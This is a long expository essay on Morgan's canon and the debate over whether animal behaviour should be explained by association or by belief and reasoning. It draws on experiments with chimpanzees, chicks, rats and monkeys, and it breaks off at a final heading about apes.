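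Even if its premises are true, the argument shows only that Tony's trick isn't evidence of reason. Morgan went further and concluded that animals probably don't reason, although he said he didn't want to deny dogmatically that they do. He based this conclusion on his judgement that association could explain all but a small percentage of the reported cases, and he expected further investigation to explain the rest.

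### Protection against seeing too many minds

Another defence of the canon, independent of how minds evolved, is that it may correct a bias in observers. People readily attribute thoughts to other things, as Weizenbaum's secretary did when she wanted to be alone with a program that returned stock questions. If observers usually err by attributing too much, a rule that pushes them the other way could make them right more often, even if many animals do reason. *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists* recommends the canon partly as a reason to be cautious about explaining animals in human terms.

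Morgan's own view was slightly different. As Thomas points out, Morgan thought we have to interpret animals by analogy with ourselves, because we have no other mind to start from. But he warned against explaining their behaviour "in the most natural manner", which usually means the way we would explain a neighbour's. He accepted that such explanations are good enough for farmers and pet owners, but thought their practical success made people too confident that they were true.

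Karin-D'Arcy uses the example of a driver who moves off when a traffic light turns green. The driver may understand that the light means the cross traffic has stopped, may simply have learned what one does at traffic lights, or may move because other drivers honk at those who don't. Someone watching can't tell which. Even among people, then, the same behaviour can have several causes, which weakens the common argument that if an animal behaves as we do, it must be thinking what we think. Karin-D'Arcy recommends accepting the most general mechanism that reasonably explains the behaviour until further tests rule it out.

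Karin-D'Arcy also worries about treating humanlike thought as the default. Many experiments on apes use only a few animals, and other researchers rarely repeat them, so they may fail to refute the default even when it is false. The worry is fair, but weak experiments would protect associative explanations equally well if those were the default. The argument therefore depends on people wrongly attributing humanlike thought more often than they wrongly deny it, which critics of the canon dispute.

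Heyes gives some reason to expect that published work is biased towards explanations that mention what an animal "understands". These explanations are easier to think of and to follow, even for specialists, than theories of associative learning, which are technical and often go against common sense. They also appeal more to journalists and to the editors of general science journals.

### Chimpanzees and rustling paper

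Heyes illustrates the problem with an experiment by Victoria Horner and colleagues on six female chimpanzees. Each chimpanzee took tokens of two colours from a bucket. One colour earned a slice of banana each for her and a partner in the next enclosure, and the other earned a slice only for her. The chimpanzees chose the shared reward more often than the selfish one, but when there was no partner they chose at random. The experimenters took this as evidence against the view that chimpanzees are indifferent to each other's welfare.

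The banana came wrapped in paper that rustled loudly. Heyes suggests that the chimpanzees learned to like the rustling because they heard it just before they ate, much as Pavlov's dogs learned to like the sound of a bell. The shared reward produced two rustles and the selfish one only one, so the chimpanzees may have chosen the shared reward for the noise. Without a partner, neither choice produced a second rustle, so they no longer had that reason to prefer the shared reward.

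Heyes claims only that the experimenters should have considered this possibility, not that it is what happened. Researchers have found associative learning in every major group of vertebrates, as well as in insects, molluscs and flatworms. It also contributes to complicated human abilities. People who are better at learning associations tend to do better on intelligence tests, even allowing for differences in their memory and speed. So before any experiment begins, we have good reason to think that chimpanzees can learn by association, whereas the experimenters wanted to find out whether chimpanzees know and care about a partner's needs.

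Heyes's position is more modest than Morgan's. She thinks associative learning is always a serious candidate explanation, but she rejects the canon as a way of breaking ties. If both explanations fit, researchers have to find a case in which the explanations predict different results. They could give the partner unwrapped banana, for instance, and see whether the chimpanzees still preferred to share. Her position avoids the doubtful premises about evolution, but it doesn't tell researchers which explanation to prefer when they can't do the deciding experiment.

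### How the canon differs from the indispensability test

The canon and the indispensability test both require anyone who offers a richer explanation of an animal's behaviour to show that a more modest one won't do. But the canon ranks psychological explanations against each other, while the test compares psychological explanations with mechanistic ones. Curry reads the canon as calling for the least mentalistic interpretation that is still fair, and says people have often misread it as condemning any talk of minds where a behaviourist account is available. Steward (2018), in *Morgan's Canon*, argues that psychologists have applied it where Morgan never intended, and that it has led them to interpret animals too mechanistically.

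In Bennett's example, a monkey may call because it wants its companions to believe that a leopard is nearby, or only because it wants them to climb trees. The canon favours the second explanation, but both attribute desires to the monkey, so applying the canon here doesn't settle whether we should attribute any.

Even Morgan's lower explanations can involve something very like belief. He discussed a dog that chased a rabbit along a curved shrubbery nearly every morning and always lost it down a drain at the end. One day the dog ran straight to the drain and caught the rabbit. The writer who reported this concluded that the dog had worked out that the chord of a circle is shorter than its arc. Morgan thought that the sight of the rabbit had merely suggested the drain. The psychologist L. T. Hobhouse objected that the dog wanted the rabbit, not the drain, and so must have expected the rabbit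 to be there. Morgan replied that this was what he had meant. Such an expectation is false if the rabbit goes somewhere else, and it explains the shortcut only if the dog also wants the rabbit. That makes the explanation intentional, although Morgan classed the behaviour as intelligence and not reason.

Modern associative explanations are often closer to mechanism. According to Heyes, most researchers who study associative learning assume that animals store only copies or traces of what they have sensed. These can't be true or false, so an explanation in these terms doesn't ascribe beliefs. For someone who thinks of association this way, choosing between association and reasoning comes close to choosing between mechanism and belief, which may be one reason people confuse the canon with the test.

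The two would also differ if a physiologist traced every nerve signal that took the dog to the drain. On the strictest version of the test, the dog's beliefs would then have no causal role left. But nerve signals have no place on Morgan's psychological scale, so the canon gives no reason to prefer them to the dog's expectation as an explanation. Morgan thought that mental and nervous processes were two aspects of the same events.

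The canon also doesn't require anyone to look for what an animal's actions have in common. Suppose an animal had learned a thousand ways of getting food, each on its own, as Tony learned to lift the latch. Morgan could explain them one at a time and would never need to mention reason. Bennett would consider them all together, and if getting food was the only thing that connected them, he would be willing to say that the animal acted as it did because it thought it would get food.

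## The case against preferring the lower explanation

A visitor who first saw Tony open the gate after those three weeks would have had no evidence to show whether the dog understood latches or had hit on the trick by accident. Under Morgan's canon, the visitor should at least not conclude that Tony understood latches. Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, thinks the visitor should accept neither explanation until the evidence favours one, and calls this principle evidentialism.

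### Four rules with one name

Fitzpatrick distinguishes four things people mean by the canon. The behaviourists, who tried to explain behaviour without mentioning minds, took it to ban all mental explanations of animal behaviour. Fitzpatrick rejects this version, the Prohibitive Canon, because whether animals have mental states is an empirical question that no rule of method can settle in advance. Nobody can observe mental states directly, but the same is true of the Higgs boson, which physicists accept because of what it explains.

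Under the Conservative Canon, researchers accept the lowest explanation that fits the data. Edward Wasserman and Thomas Zentall wrote in 2006 that, without clear evidence of a more complex process, "we must then conclude" that a simpler one is enough. The weaker Restraining Canon forbids researchers to accept a higher explanation while a lower one is available, but lets them accept neither. Morgan wavered between the two. The Cautionary Canon is only a warning to students about how often their predecessors jumped to conclusions.

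Evidentialism is close to the Restraining Canon, but it applies in both directions. Under both, the visitor can't say that Tony understands latches, but under evidentialism the visitor can't say that he doesn't, either. Morgan had more evidence because he had watched the dozen outings, so an evidentialist can agree with him about Tony without using any canon. Relevant evidence can also include an animal's brain, its way of life and what its close relatives can do.

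Fitzpatrick adds that some researchers apply the Restraining Canon far too strictly, by demanding results that have no possible lower explanation. Scientists can almost never rule out every alternative, only make the alternatives less plausible than the explanation they favour.

Evidentialism doesn't apply directly to the choice between belief and mechanism. Understanding and accident are rival accounts of how Tony learned his trick, so evidence for one counts against the other. Maria's belief about the biscuits and the signals in her spinal cord are not rivals in this way. But the indispensability test, like the canon, favors one side when two explanations do equally well. Bennett's reason for this was that mechanistic concepts are more basic. Fitzpatrick complains that nobody has found a comparable reason for the canon's general preference for lower faculties.

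### What happens when one side wins by default

The philosopher Peter Carruthers applied the Conservative Canon to metacognition, the capacity to think about one's own mental states, as people do when they notice they are unsure. In 2008 he argued that the experiments said to reveal metacognition in animals could be explained without it, and provisionally concluded that animals don't have it. Fitzpatrick calls this "armchair denialism" because it accepts the lower explanation merely for being possible.

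Carruthers thought metacognition was rare because it makes heavy demands on the mind and requires ordinary reasoning to be in place first. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth similarly defends the canon on the grounds that simple forms of learning are known to be widespread. If lower processes are more common, a lower explanation is more probable before anyone does an experiment. Fitzpatrick accepts such reasoning for particular animals, and agrees that metacognition is probably too much for a fruit fly's tiny brain. But he says research on metacognition is too young for anyone to know how common it is, and the argument is weakest for apes, because their close relatives, humans, certainly have it.

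The fact that association is common also shows only that a chimpanzee can learn that way, which hardly anyone disputes. It doesn't show that the chimpanzee learned this particular thing by association, just as a pupil's ability to guess doesn't show that a right answer was a guess. Marta Halina's entry on the canon in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2026) describes a more modest use for the same facts. If researchers already know that a species learns by association, they may reasonably try to rule that out before inferring anything more sophisticated, which helps them decide which experiment to do first but doesn't settle its result.

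Fitzpatrick thinks the default has also protected associative theories from criticism. The psychologist Randy Gallistel has long argued that traditional associative theories can't explain even the standard conditioning experiments, and that richer theories, in which animals store and process information, do better. If Gallistel is right, researchers have been defaulting to an explanation that fails in the cases it was designed for.

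Fitzpatrick's other example is Karl von Frisch, who worked for decades before establishing that honeybees tell one another where food is by dancing. All that time a lower explanation was available, namely that bees follow the scent of those returning to the hive. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch might never have discovered the dance language if he had accepted the scent explanation. That risk is real, but von Frisch could have obeyed the Restraining Canon throughout, because a scientist can work on a hypothesis for years without yet accepting it.

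### Kinds of simplicity

Morgan denied that the canon was a rule of simplicity, but many later defenders have said that lower explanations are simpler and scientists should prefer simple explanations. Fitzpatrick doubts that simplicity is ever in itself a reason to accept an explanation. Even if it is, an explanation can be simple in one way and complicated in another.

One explanation can be simpler than another because it involves fewer processes. An animal that only associates has one process fewer than an animal that also reasons. But explaining each of an animal's ways of getting food by a separate mechanism may involve more processes than explaining them all by one general ability. Explanations can also differ in how many evolutionary changes they require, or in how many adjustable parameters they have, which are numbers a researcher must set using the data. And an associative explanation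 may need extra assumptions about an animal's past, because the animal can only have learned links that it had a chance to experience.

A low place on Morgan's psychological scale isn't obviously a kind of simplicity, since it doesn't involve having less of anything in particular. The conference paper *Adjudicating and Interpretating Morgan’s Canons* tries to rescue the canon by turning it into a rule about quantities. Anyone who invokes it would have to specify what they are counting (processes, structures, inputs or energy, for example) and why having less of it favors a theory in the case at hand. That would be an improvement, but the justification for preferring a theory would then come mostly from that reason, and the canon would add very little.

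Voudouris, Cheke and Halina point out in *The Future Is Computational Comparative Cognition* that researchers often take a theory to be simpler because it is written as equations. This can make associative theories look simpler than they are, since they have had equations for decades while many of their rivals exist only in words.

### One change or two

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the primatologist Frans de Waal have pointed out that counting evolutionary changes can favour the higher explanation. Suppose humans and chimpanzees can solve a certain problem and monkeys can't, and we know that humans solve it by reasoning. Chimpanzees might reason too, or they might use some other process. In the family trees below, R marks where reasoning evolved and A marks where the other process evolved.

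```
Chimpanzees reason: one change

                  ┌─────── humans
        ┌───(R)───┤
        │         └─────── chimpanzees
────────┤
        └───────────────── monkeys

Chimpanzees use another process: two changes

                  ┌──(R)── humans
        ┌─────────┤
        │         └──(A)── chimpanzees
────────┤
        └───────────────── monkeys
```

If chimpanzees reason, reasoning could have evolved once, in an ancestor that they share with us but not with monkeys. If they use another process, that process and our reasoning had to evolve separately. Such changes are presumably rare, so a history that needs only one is more probable. If each change had, say, a one in ten chance of happening on any given branch, the first history would be roughly ten times as probable as the second.

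Sober's argument depends on the other process being new. Monkeys can learn by association, and so, almost certainly, could the ancestor of all three groups. If chimpanzees solve the problem by ordinary association, the second tree doesn't need the A, and each tree involves one change. A defender of the lower explanation would still have to explain why monkeys fail, but the reason might be that their hands are clumsier. So the argument works against explanations that rely on a process special to chimpanzees, but is much weaker against the kind of explanation that Morgan gave of Tony's behavior.

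The argument from evolutionary parsimony also applies only to close relatives. The last common ancestor of humans and crows lived more than 300 million years ago, and many of its other descendants show no sign of reasoning. If crows reason, they probably evolved the ability separately, so attributing reasoning to them doesn't reduce the number of evolutionary changes we have to assume.

### Counting parameters

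Counting parameters can also favour either side, as an invented experiment shows. Two chimpanzees, Ada and Bea, can beg for food from a person who is in one of six positions. The person can see the chimpanzee in three of the positions (facing it, sitting sideways or looking over a shoulder) but not in the other three (with a turned back, closed eyes or a bucket over the head). Each chimpanzee gets twenty trials per position.

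The lower explanation is that a chimpanzee has learned six separate habits, one for each position. This explanation has six adjustable parameters, one for the chance of begging in each position. The higher explanation is that the chimpanzee begs according to whether it thinks the person can see it. This explanation needs only two parameters, one for when the person can see and one for when the person can't.

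Ada begs 16, 15 and 17 times in the three positions where the person can see her, and 4, 5 and 3 times in the three where the person can't. Bea begs 19, 17 and 12 times in the positions where she can be seen, and 1, 2 and 9 times in the others. Each begs 48 times out of 60 when the person can see her and 12 times out of 60 otherwise.

The six habits are bound to fit each record at least as well, because six numbers can follow the data more closely than two. But some of what they follow may be chance, which won't be repeated next time. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out a correction for this. A researcher first sets the parameters to the values that fit best, and takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the explanation then gives to the actual record. This measures the fit, and a number closer to zero is better. The researcher then subtracts one for each adjustable parameter.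 (Statisticians usually multiply the result by −2 and look for the lowest score, which gives the same ranking.)

| Chimpanzee | Explanation | Fit | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Six habits | −59.4 | 6 | −65.4 |
| Ada | Whether the person can see | −60.0 | 2 | −62.0 |
| Bea | Six habits | −50.1 | 6 | −56.1 |
| Bea | Whether the person can see | −60.0 | 2 | −62.0 |

For Ada, the six habits fit only slightly better, not enough to justify their four extra parameters, so the higher explanation is preferable. The lower explanation is preferable for Bea, who treats the positions so differently that the extra parameters are justified.

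Neither result favours higher or lower explanations as such. A chimpanzee may just have learned to beg whenever it sees an open eye. That explanation is lower on Morgan's scale than one about what the person can see, but both have two parameters and sort the six positions in the same way, so they get the same score for each chimpanzee. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need a position in which the eyes are open but the person can't see, or the reverse. The score also estimates only how well an explanation would predict more trials of the same kind, which is a narrower question than whether the explanation is true.

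### Two ways to be wrong

A researcher can be wrong about an animal by ascribing an ability that it lacks or by denying one that it has. Statisticians call these type 1 and type 2 errors. Sober objects that the canon guards against the first by making the second more likely. He warned in 1998 that it may lead us to miss ways in which animals really are like us. Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss named the second error "anthropectomy", as a counterpart to "anthropomorphism". In 2014 they criticised the habit of treating the absence of an ability as the null hypothesis, the assumption that stands unless an experiment overturns it. An experiment, especially a small one, can fail to overturn that assumption without confirming it.

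In a hundred cases where the evidence is evenly balanced, a researcher who follows the Conservative Canon would deny the higher ability every time. If seventy of the animals have it, the researcher makes seventy mistakes. The policy makes fewer mistakes than always attributing the ability only if most of the animals lack it, and nobody knows whether most do. An evidentialist would make no mistakes in these cases, but would reach no conclusions either. That is acceptable in a journal, but less helpful to somebody who has to decide now how to house the animals and needs to consider which mistake would be worse.

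Jerry Fodor jokingly made the same point by proposing "Fodor's Pop Gun", a rule against explaining an action by a lower faculty when a higher one will do. He asked why it shouldn't be as good as Morgan's canon.

Defenders of the canon can reply that it corrects a bias, because people overestimate animals' minds more often than they underestimate them. Curry cites Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's short film of moving triangles, which viewers describe as if the shapes had feelings and plans. Deborah Kelemen's group found that education makes people less likely to accept false purpose-based explanations of nature, but that specialising as a scientist does not make them any less likely to do so.

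The bias towards anthropomorphism is the best reply to Sober and Fodor, but this evidence for it is mostly about people's first reactions. Comparative psychologists have also been trained to avoid attributing too much to animals, with hardly any warning about attributing too little. Fitzpatrick points out that many of them once assumed, without much evidence, that conditioning could explain all animal behaviour. A century of such training might have cancelled or reversed the original bias, and we can't learn from studies of triangles whether it has. The philosopher Mike Dacey agrees that the bias exists but doubts that the canon is a good cure, because telling people to avoid humanlike explanations doesn't help them think of the others.

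*Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* proposes leaving the biases uncorrected. It argues that the field learns most when researchers with opposite principles compete, so each researcher may as well follow their own hunch about which side will turn out to be right. This could work if the two camps were about equally strong and both could publish their results, but it would work badly if one camp also decided what counted as the default.

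### Comparing animals with an ideal

Cameron Buckner's *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013) traces the bias instead to what researchers assume about humans. They often define an ability by the human case, and then greatly overestimate how well humans usually exercise it. Buckner calls this combination "anthropofabulation". When an animal falls short of the ideal, researchers explain its behavior as associative, even though a person observed in the same way might fall short too.

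Karin-D'Arcy gives the example of a driver who may move off at a green light without thinking about the cross traffic. If a chimpanzee learned to stop and start at traffic lights, a sceptic would say that it was only responding to a colour. Most drivers probably do the same on most mornings, yet nobody concludes that humans can't understand traffic. Similarly, a chimpanzee might judge what someone can see by looking at the person's eyes, as humans do. Showing that the chimpanzee relies on a visible cue therefore doesn't show that it has no concept of seeing, unless it shows the same about humans.

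Buckner's remedy comes from David Hume, who held that if people and animals perform the same mental operation, we should explain it the same way in both. In practice, this means comparing what animals do with what people actually do under similar conditions, not with what people say about themselves.

A defender of the canon can accept all this. Even if drivers and chimpanzees both rely on association at traffic lights, the driver can explain what the light is for when asked, and may slow down if it is obviously broken. So the fair comparison removes a bad reason for denying that chimpanzees understand such things, but gives no reason to think they do.

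### A log that looks like a cannon

Curry defends a much weaker version of Morgan's canon. Curry compares it to a Quaker gun, a log that soldiers set up to look like a cannon. The log can't hurt anyone, but it may make an advancing enemy hesitate. Curry thinks the canon should likewise make researchers hesitate before they announce that an animal reasons.

Anyone who interprets animals by analogy with themselves, as Morgan did, will think of a humanlike explanation first. On Curry's reading, the canon only requires them to check whether another explanation is equally fair before accepting that one. When Morgan presented the rule to a congress in 1892, it included the word "fairly", which excludes far-fetched explanations. This matters because someone with enough ingenuity can describe any behaviour without mentioning a mind.

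According to Curry, the canon did harm because Morgan combined it with two other ideas. He ranked all mental processes on one scale with human reason at the top, and he assumed that any mind must be a reduced version of the human one. A researcher who accepts both ideas will see only a less mental explanation as the alternative to a humanlike one, and will overlook the possibility that the animal has a sophisticated ability unlike any of ours.

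As an account of what Morgan did, this is slightly too kind. Romanes had claimed that dogs have a general idea of "good for eating", apart from any particular food. Morgan replied that a dog need only recognise particular things as good to eat. Because that explanation was fair, he refused to credit dogs with the general idea, though he had no evidence that they lacked it. By Curry's own account, the lower explanation "won the day".

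As advice, Curry's version is almost the same as Fitzpatrick's Cautionary Canon, to which Fitzpatrick has no great objection. He complains only that students are warned far more often about attributing too much to animals than about attributing too little. He and Curry disagree mainly about which mistake researchers now make more often, which is an empirical question about psychologists.

### What comparative psychologists say they do

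Most critics of the canon have relied on quotations from textbooks and articles, but Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton (2021), in *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, surveyed researchers directly. They wrote to about a thousand people who had recently published in any of six journals on animal behaviour and cognition, and 210 completed the survey. After reading a version of the canon that included the word "fairly", 38.6% of respondents agreed somewhat and 31.9% agreed strongly that it "is important to use when interpreting the results of animal cognition research".

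That is a large majority, but the question didn't distinguish between versions of the canon. People could agree with the statement whether they always accept the lower explanation or only want rival explanations considered, and the written comments suggest that both kinds did. Thirty respondents stressed the importance of parsimony, and one of them said that the burden of proof lies with whoever proposes the more complicated explanation. Sixteen criticised or qualified the canon. Some thought that it often increased bias, or that nobody could say which processes were lower without already being biased. Another respondent found the canon little help in practice because of its conflict with family trees.

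Other answers bear on which mistake is more common. Asked about papers submitted for publication, 56% of respondents thought other researchers were likely to claim more than their data justified, and 43% thought others' claims were about right, so almost nobody thought others claimed too little. This gives Curry some support, although researchers can also overclaim by saying that an animal lacks an ability. Yet 86% said their own claims were appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with the 56%, so researchers' reports of their own habits are only moderate evidence of what they do.

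*Morgan's canon and the associative–cognitive distinction today* (Voudouris, Farrar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed over 200 comparative psychologists about the canon. Critics often describe the canon as a rule for preferring associative explanations to cognitive ones, which involve something like reasoning or representation. The psychologists surveyed did not appear to understand it that way, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, whose entry is by one of the survey's authors. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), a commentary in the same issue of the journal, took the survey to show that comparative psychologists still value the canon but apply it more flexibly and less dogmatically than researchers used to.

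These results count against the Prohibitive Canon as a description of current practice, and probably against the Conservative Canon too. Fitzpatrick had already suggested that many people who state the Conservative Canon don't follow it. But his criticism of the published arguments still applies, because someone who reads a paper that invokes the canon can judge only the argument it gives.

Voudouris (2025), the survey's first author, has since argued in *Analogies And The Associative-Cognitive Distinction In Comparative Psychology* that the line between associative and cognitive is so hard to draw because the labels mainly reflect where a hypothesis came from. Researchers get some ideas by analogy with human psychology and others by analogy with theories of associative learning. Both are sensible sources, but they don't divide the processes in animals' heads into two kinds. If that is right,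 experimenters learn very little about whether to believe a hypothesis from knowing that it is "associative", and have to work out what each particular hypothesis predicts.

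## Whether animal experiments can separate belief from association

A rat in a box presses a lever and gets a sugar pellet. It may press because it wants a pellet and believes that pressing brings one, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. Both hypotheses predict that the rat will keep pressing, so to choose between them, an experimenter has to find a situation in which their predictions differ.

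Experimenters have looked for beliefs about three subjects. The rat's belief would be about the world. A monkey that knows it is unsure of an answer has a belief about its own state of mind. An ape that expects a man to search an empty box, because he didn't see somebody empty it, has a belief about what he believes. An animal could have beliefs about levers and boxes without thinking about anyone's beliefs, so apes might have beliefs even if they turned out not to read minds.

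### Criteria for belief and desire

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed criteria for the rat's kind of belief in 1990 and defended them in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson 1995). They argue that an action warrants an intentional explanation only if experiments show that it depends on a belief that the action has a certain effect and on a desire for that effect. To test for the belief, an experimenter changes the action's effect. An animal that acts because it expects a certain effect should change its behavior once it has had a chance to learn of the change. To test for the desire, the experimenter makes the effect less attractive and sees whether the animal stops performing the action.

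Heyes and Dickinson meant these criteria to be strict. They pointed out that it is tempting to explain even a sunflower's turning to the light by what the sunflower wants. They thought nobody could take seriously the idea that animals have real beliefs until scientists and philosophers had specified when such explanations are unacceptable.

### Chicks that chased their food away

Hershberger's *An approach through the looking-glass* (1986) describes an experiment on 40 hungry chicks, four days old at the start, that had already learned to eat from a small cup. Hershberger tested each chick alone in a runway, where photocells tracked it and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For half the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. Walking ten centimetres towards the cup left it ten centimetres further away, so these chicks could reach their food only by walking away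 from it, which made the cup follow and catch up. For the other half, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so they could catch it by walking further than usual.

Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup in each trial. When only the cup moved, chicks that could catch it by approaching succeeded on 99% of trials, and chicks that had to walk away from it succeeded on 35%. When everything the chick could see moved with the cup, the success rates were 94% and 22%. The unsuccessful chicks reached the cup on at least 97% of trials once Hershberger switched off the motor, so they had not failed because they were too weak or too full to try.

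Heyes and Dickinson hold that chicks like these fail the belief criterion. If a chick approached food because it believed that approaching would get it the food, it should have given up that belief within a hundred trials. The simplest rival explanation is that the sight of food, or of anything that signals food, makes a chick approach whether or not approaching gets it the food.

*Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks* (Woodruff and Starr, 1978) independently supports this rival explanation. Woodruff and Starr force-fed chicks from hatching, so the birds had never walked up to food or pecked at it. The chicks still approached a small light and made feeding movements at it when it came on before food, but not when it came on before sand. They could not have learned that approaching brings food, because approaching had never brought them any.

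But Hershberger's chicks learned more than you would guess from their average scores. When only the cup moved, all but one of the chicks that had to walk away from it at some stage reached it four times in a row from the furthest starting point, half a metre from the goal. They walked to a strip of glitter tape that marked where the cup would meet them, then turned and ate. As they improved, they began to turn too early, saw the cup, and chased it away. One chick in the harder arrangement succeeded on all but six of its last sixty trials by walking sideways with its head up, so that it didn't look at the cup until it had arrived.

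Hershberger compares the cup to a keyboard with the wrong letters on its keys. The letters disrupt a typist who knows where the keys are only if the typist reads them. Similarly, the chicks may have learned how to get the food but been unable to use what they had learned while they were looking at it. Hershberger still attributes intentions to chicks. On his account, a chick intends to see the cup get closer, and its legs carry this out automatically in a way that it can't reverse.

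### Allen and Bekoff's objections

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected to the criteria in 1995. They argued that no experiment can refute an ascription of belief in isolation, because someone can always save it by changing another assumption. They also thought the criteria took too little account of how animals evolved and how they live. Hershberger's runway is a fair example, since a chick's ancestors can't often have faced food that retreated at twice their speed. They suggested that a chick might reasonably go on believing that approaching food works if it gets food on about a third of its attempts.

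Heyes and Dickinson accepted the first point and said they had never thought a decisive test was possible. They gave an example of how a test can mislead. Suppose hungry rats learn to press a lever for sugar solution. If they press because they want the solution, their pressing should change when they are thirsty rather than hungry. It changes only if they have previously drunk the solution while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that the rats' desires had nothing to do with their pressing.

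They answered the suggestion about occasional success with the record of a single pigeon. A light had always come on before food, and the pigeon had begun to peck at it, as pigeons do. The experimenters then made any peck at the light cancel the food. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, the food came back, and the pecking resumed. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say that such cycles often continue indefinitely. If the pigeon pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should have weakened the belief, but these meals started the pecking again.

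This is a good argument against one belief, that pecking brings food. The pigeon might still believe that the light means food is coming, and peck because birds peck when they expect food, much as a person's mouth waters. Heyes and Dickinson asked of such cases how anyone could distinguish a belief that produces behaviour unrelated to its content from an inner state with no content. Allen and Bekoff would have to say what evidence could separate the two.

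Heyes and Dickinson also replied that evolution tends to make behaviour suit an animal's natural surroundings whether or not the animal understands anything. An experimenter can therefore distinguish understanding from behaviour that merely resembles it only where the usual connections no longer hold. That seems right, but it means success in a strange environment is much more informative than failure. An animal that copes with an arrangement its ancestors never met has probably learned something about it, whereas one that fails may just have a strong habit or instinct that gets in the way.

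### Rats and spoiled sugar

Rats did better on the criterion for desire. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe a 1981 test by Christopher Adams and Dickinson. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then gave some of them pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, until they ate fewer pellets. Other rats received the same pellets and injections, but at separate times. When all the rats could press the lever again, but no pellets came, those that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others.

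The experimenters left out the pellets so that the rats couldn't learn anything new from pressing. If the sight of the lever simply triggered pressing, because pressing had produced pellets in the past, an illness unrelated to the lever should have made no difference. If the rats pressed because they wanted pellets and believed that pressing brought them, the illness should have reduced pressing, as it did.

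A rat might also press less because it feels unwell or has become wary of the box. The psychologist Robert Rescorla tested rats that had learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution. He then made one of the foods unattractive. In a test without rewards, the rats performed the action that had produced that food less often than the other, which feeling unwell or being wary of the box wouldn't explain.

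The same action can have different causes at different times, even in one animal. In 1982, Adams found that rats pressed less after the illness if they had earned 100 pellets, but about as much as before if they had earned 500. With enough practice, pressing had apparently become a habit. The question of whether rats act on beliefs therefore has no single answer that covers everything they do.

Another complication is that the results may depend on where the action comes in the sequence that leads to food. In several experiments, rats pressed less for sugar only if they had tasted it again after the illness, apparently because they had to find out that they no longer liked it. Rescorla's rats did not need to taste the food again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that this was because nothing stood between the lever or chain and the food in Rescorla's apparatus, whereas their own rats also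 had to push open a panel.

They tested this by training sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. Half the rats got the injection, which made them ill, immediately afterwards. The rest got it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test without rewards the next day, the rats injected immediately did less of the second action than the others, but just as much of the first. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again after the illness reduced the first action but did not affect the second.

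Researchers have concluded that the action nearest the food responds to what the food has come to signal, like the chicks' approach, while the earlier action depends on the rat's experience of how the food tastes. An experimenter who measured only the later action could mistake an automatic reaction for a desire. The drop in the earlier action is better evidence of desire, because it happens only after the rat has had a chance to change what it wants.

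Even this doesn't exclude every associative explanation. Pressing might call up a trace of the pellet's taste, which might now call up disgust and stop the pressing. The experiments count against a direct link between lever and pressing, but not against a chain of links that runs through the trace of the pellet. Whether such a chain amounts to a belief depends on whether the link from pressing to pellet can be false when the dispenser is empty, which a mere trace of past experience can't be. The rats' behaviour won't show whether the link can be false in this way.

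A negative result is harder still to interpret. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) warns that in experiments on people, a deliberate action can look like a habit if the reward hasn't lost enough of its value. Psychologists could just as easily make this mistake about rats.

### Monkeys that skip the hard questions

Research on whether animals know when they are unsure ran into the same difficulty. In a typical experiment, a monkey sees a box of dots and has to classify it as sparse or dense. A right answer earns food, and a wrong one leads to a tedious wait. The monkey can also skip to the next trial. Monkeys skip mostly when the number of dots is near the borderline, as people do. They may notice that they are unsure, or they may just have learned that answering "sparse" or "dense" when there is a medium number of dots often leads to a wait.

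Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, tried to exclude that rival explanation by delaying the consequences. Monkeys and people completed a block of trials before receiving any rewards or penalties, which came in a different order from the trials, so that no outcome directly followed the trial that had earned it. Both species still skipped the hardest trials, including when they moved to new tasks under the same conditions. The experimenters concluded that the monkeys might be monitoring their own thinking, though not necessarily with full self-awareness.

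Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals*, replied that simple reinforcement learning explains these data too. Delayed rewards can still teach an animal to skip. Suppose a right answer is worth one point to the monkey, a wrong one is worth minus two because of the wait, and skipping is worth zero. If the monkey gets half the borderline boxes right, answering one lowers the block's total by half a point on average compared with skipping it. A learner that credits the total equally to everything it did in the block will often credit the wrong actions, but these errors average out over many blocks. It will gradually learn to skip the borderline boxes without representing its own uncertainty.

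So the delay made a simple explanation less obvious but didn't rule it out. The transfer to new tasks could be stronger evidence if the monkeys skipped hard trials before they could have learned from any consequences. Even then, a critic could say that they had learned to skip whenever they hesitated. Hesitation occurs in every task, and an animal can react to it without thinking about what it knows.

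Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment with two rhesus monkeys came closer to isolating an internal state. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then chose between taking a memory test and accepting a guaranteed but less attractive reward. On some trials it had to take the test. Both monkeys did better on tests they had chosen than on tests they had to take. They chose before the test pictures appeared, so they couldn't have been avoiding pictures that looked difficult. The simplest remaining explanation is that a weak memory itself causes the monkey to decline the test, much as hesitation might. This explanation doesn't require the monkey to have a belief about its memory, but it does require a memory that guides its choices.

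The dispute in all these studies is about whether monkeys have beliefs about their own minds. Even if Le Pelley is right about that, the monkeys could still believe that there are a lot of dots in the box.

### Could an ape know that someone sees?

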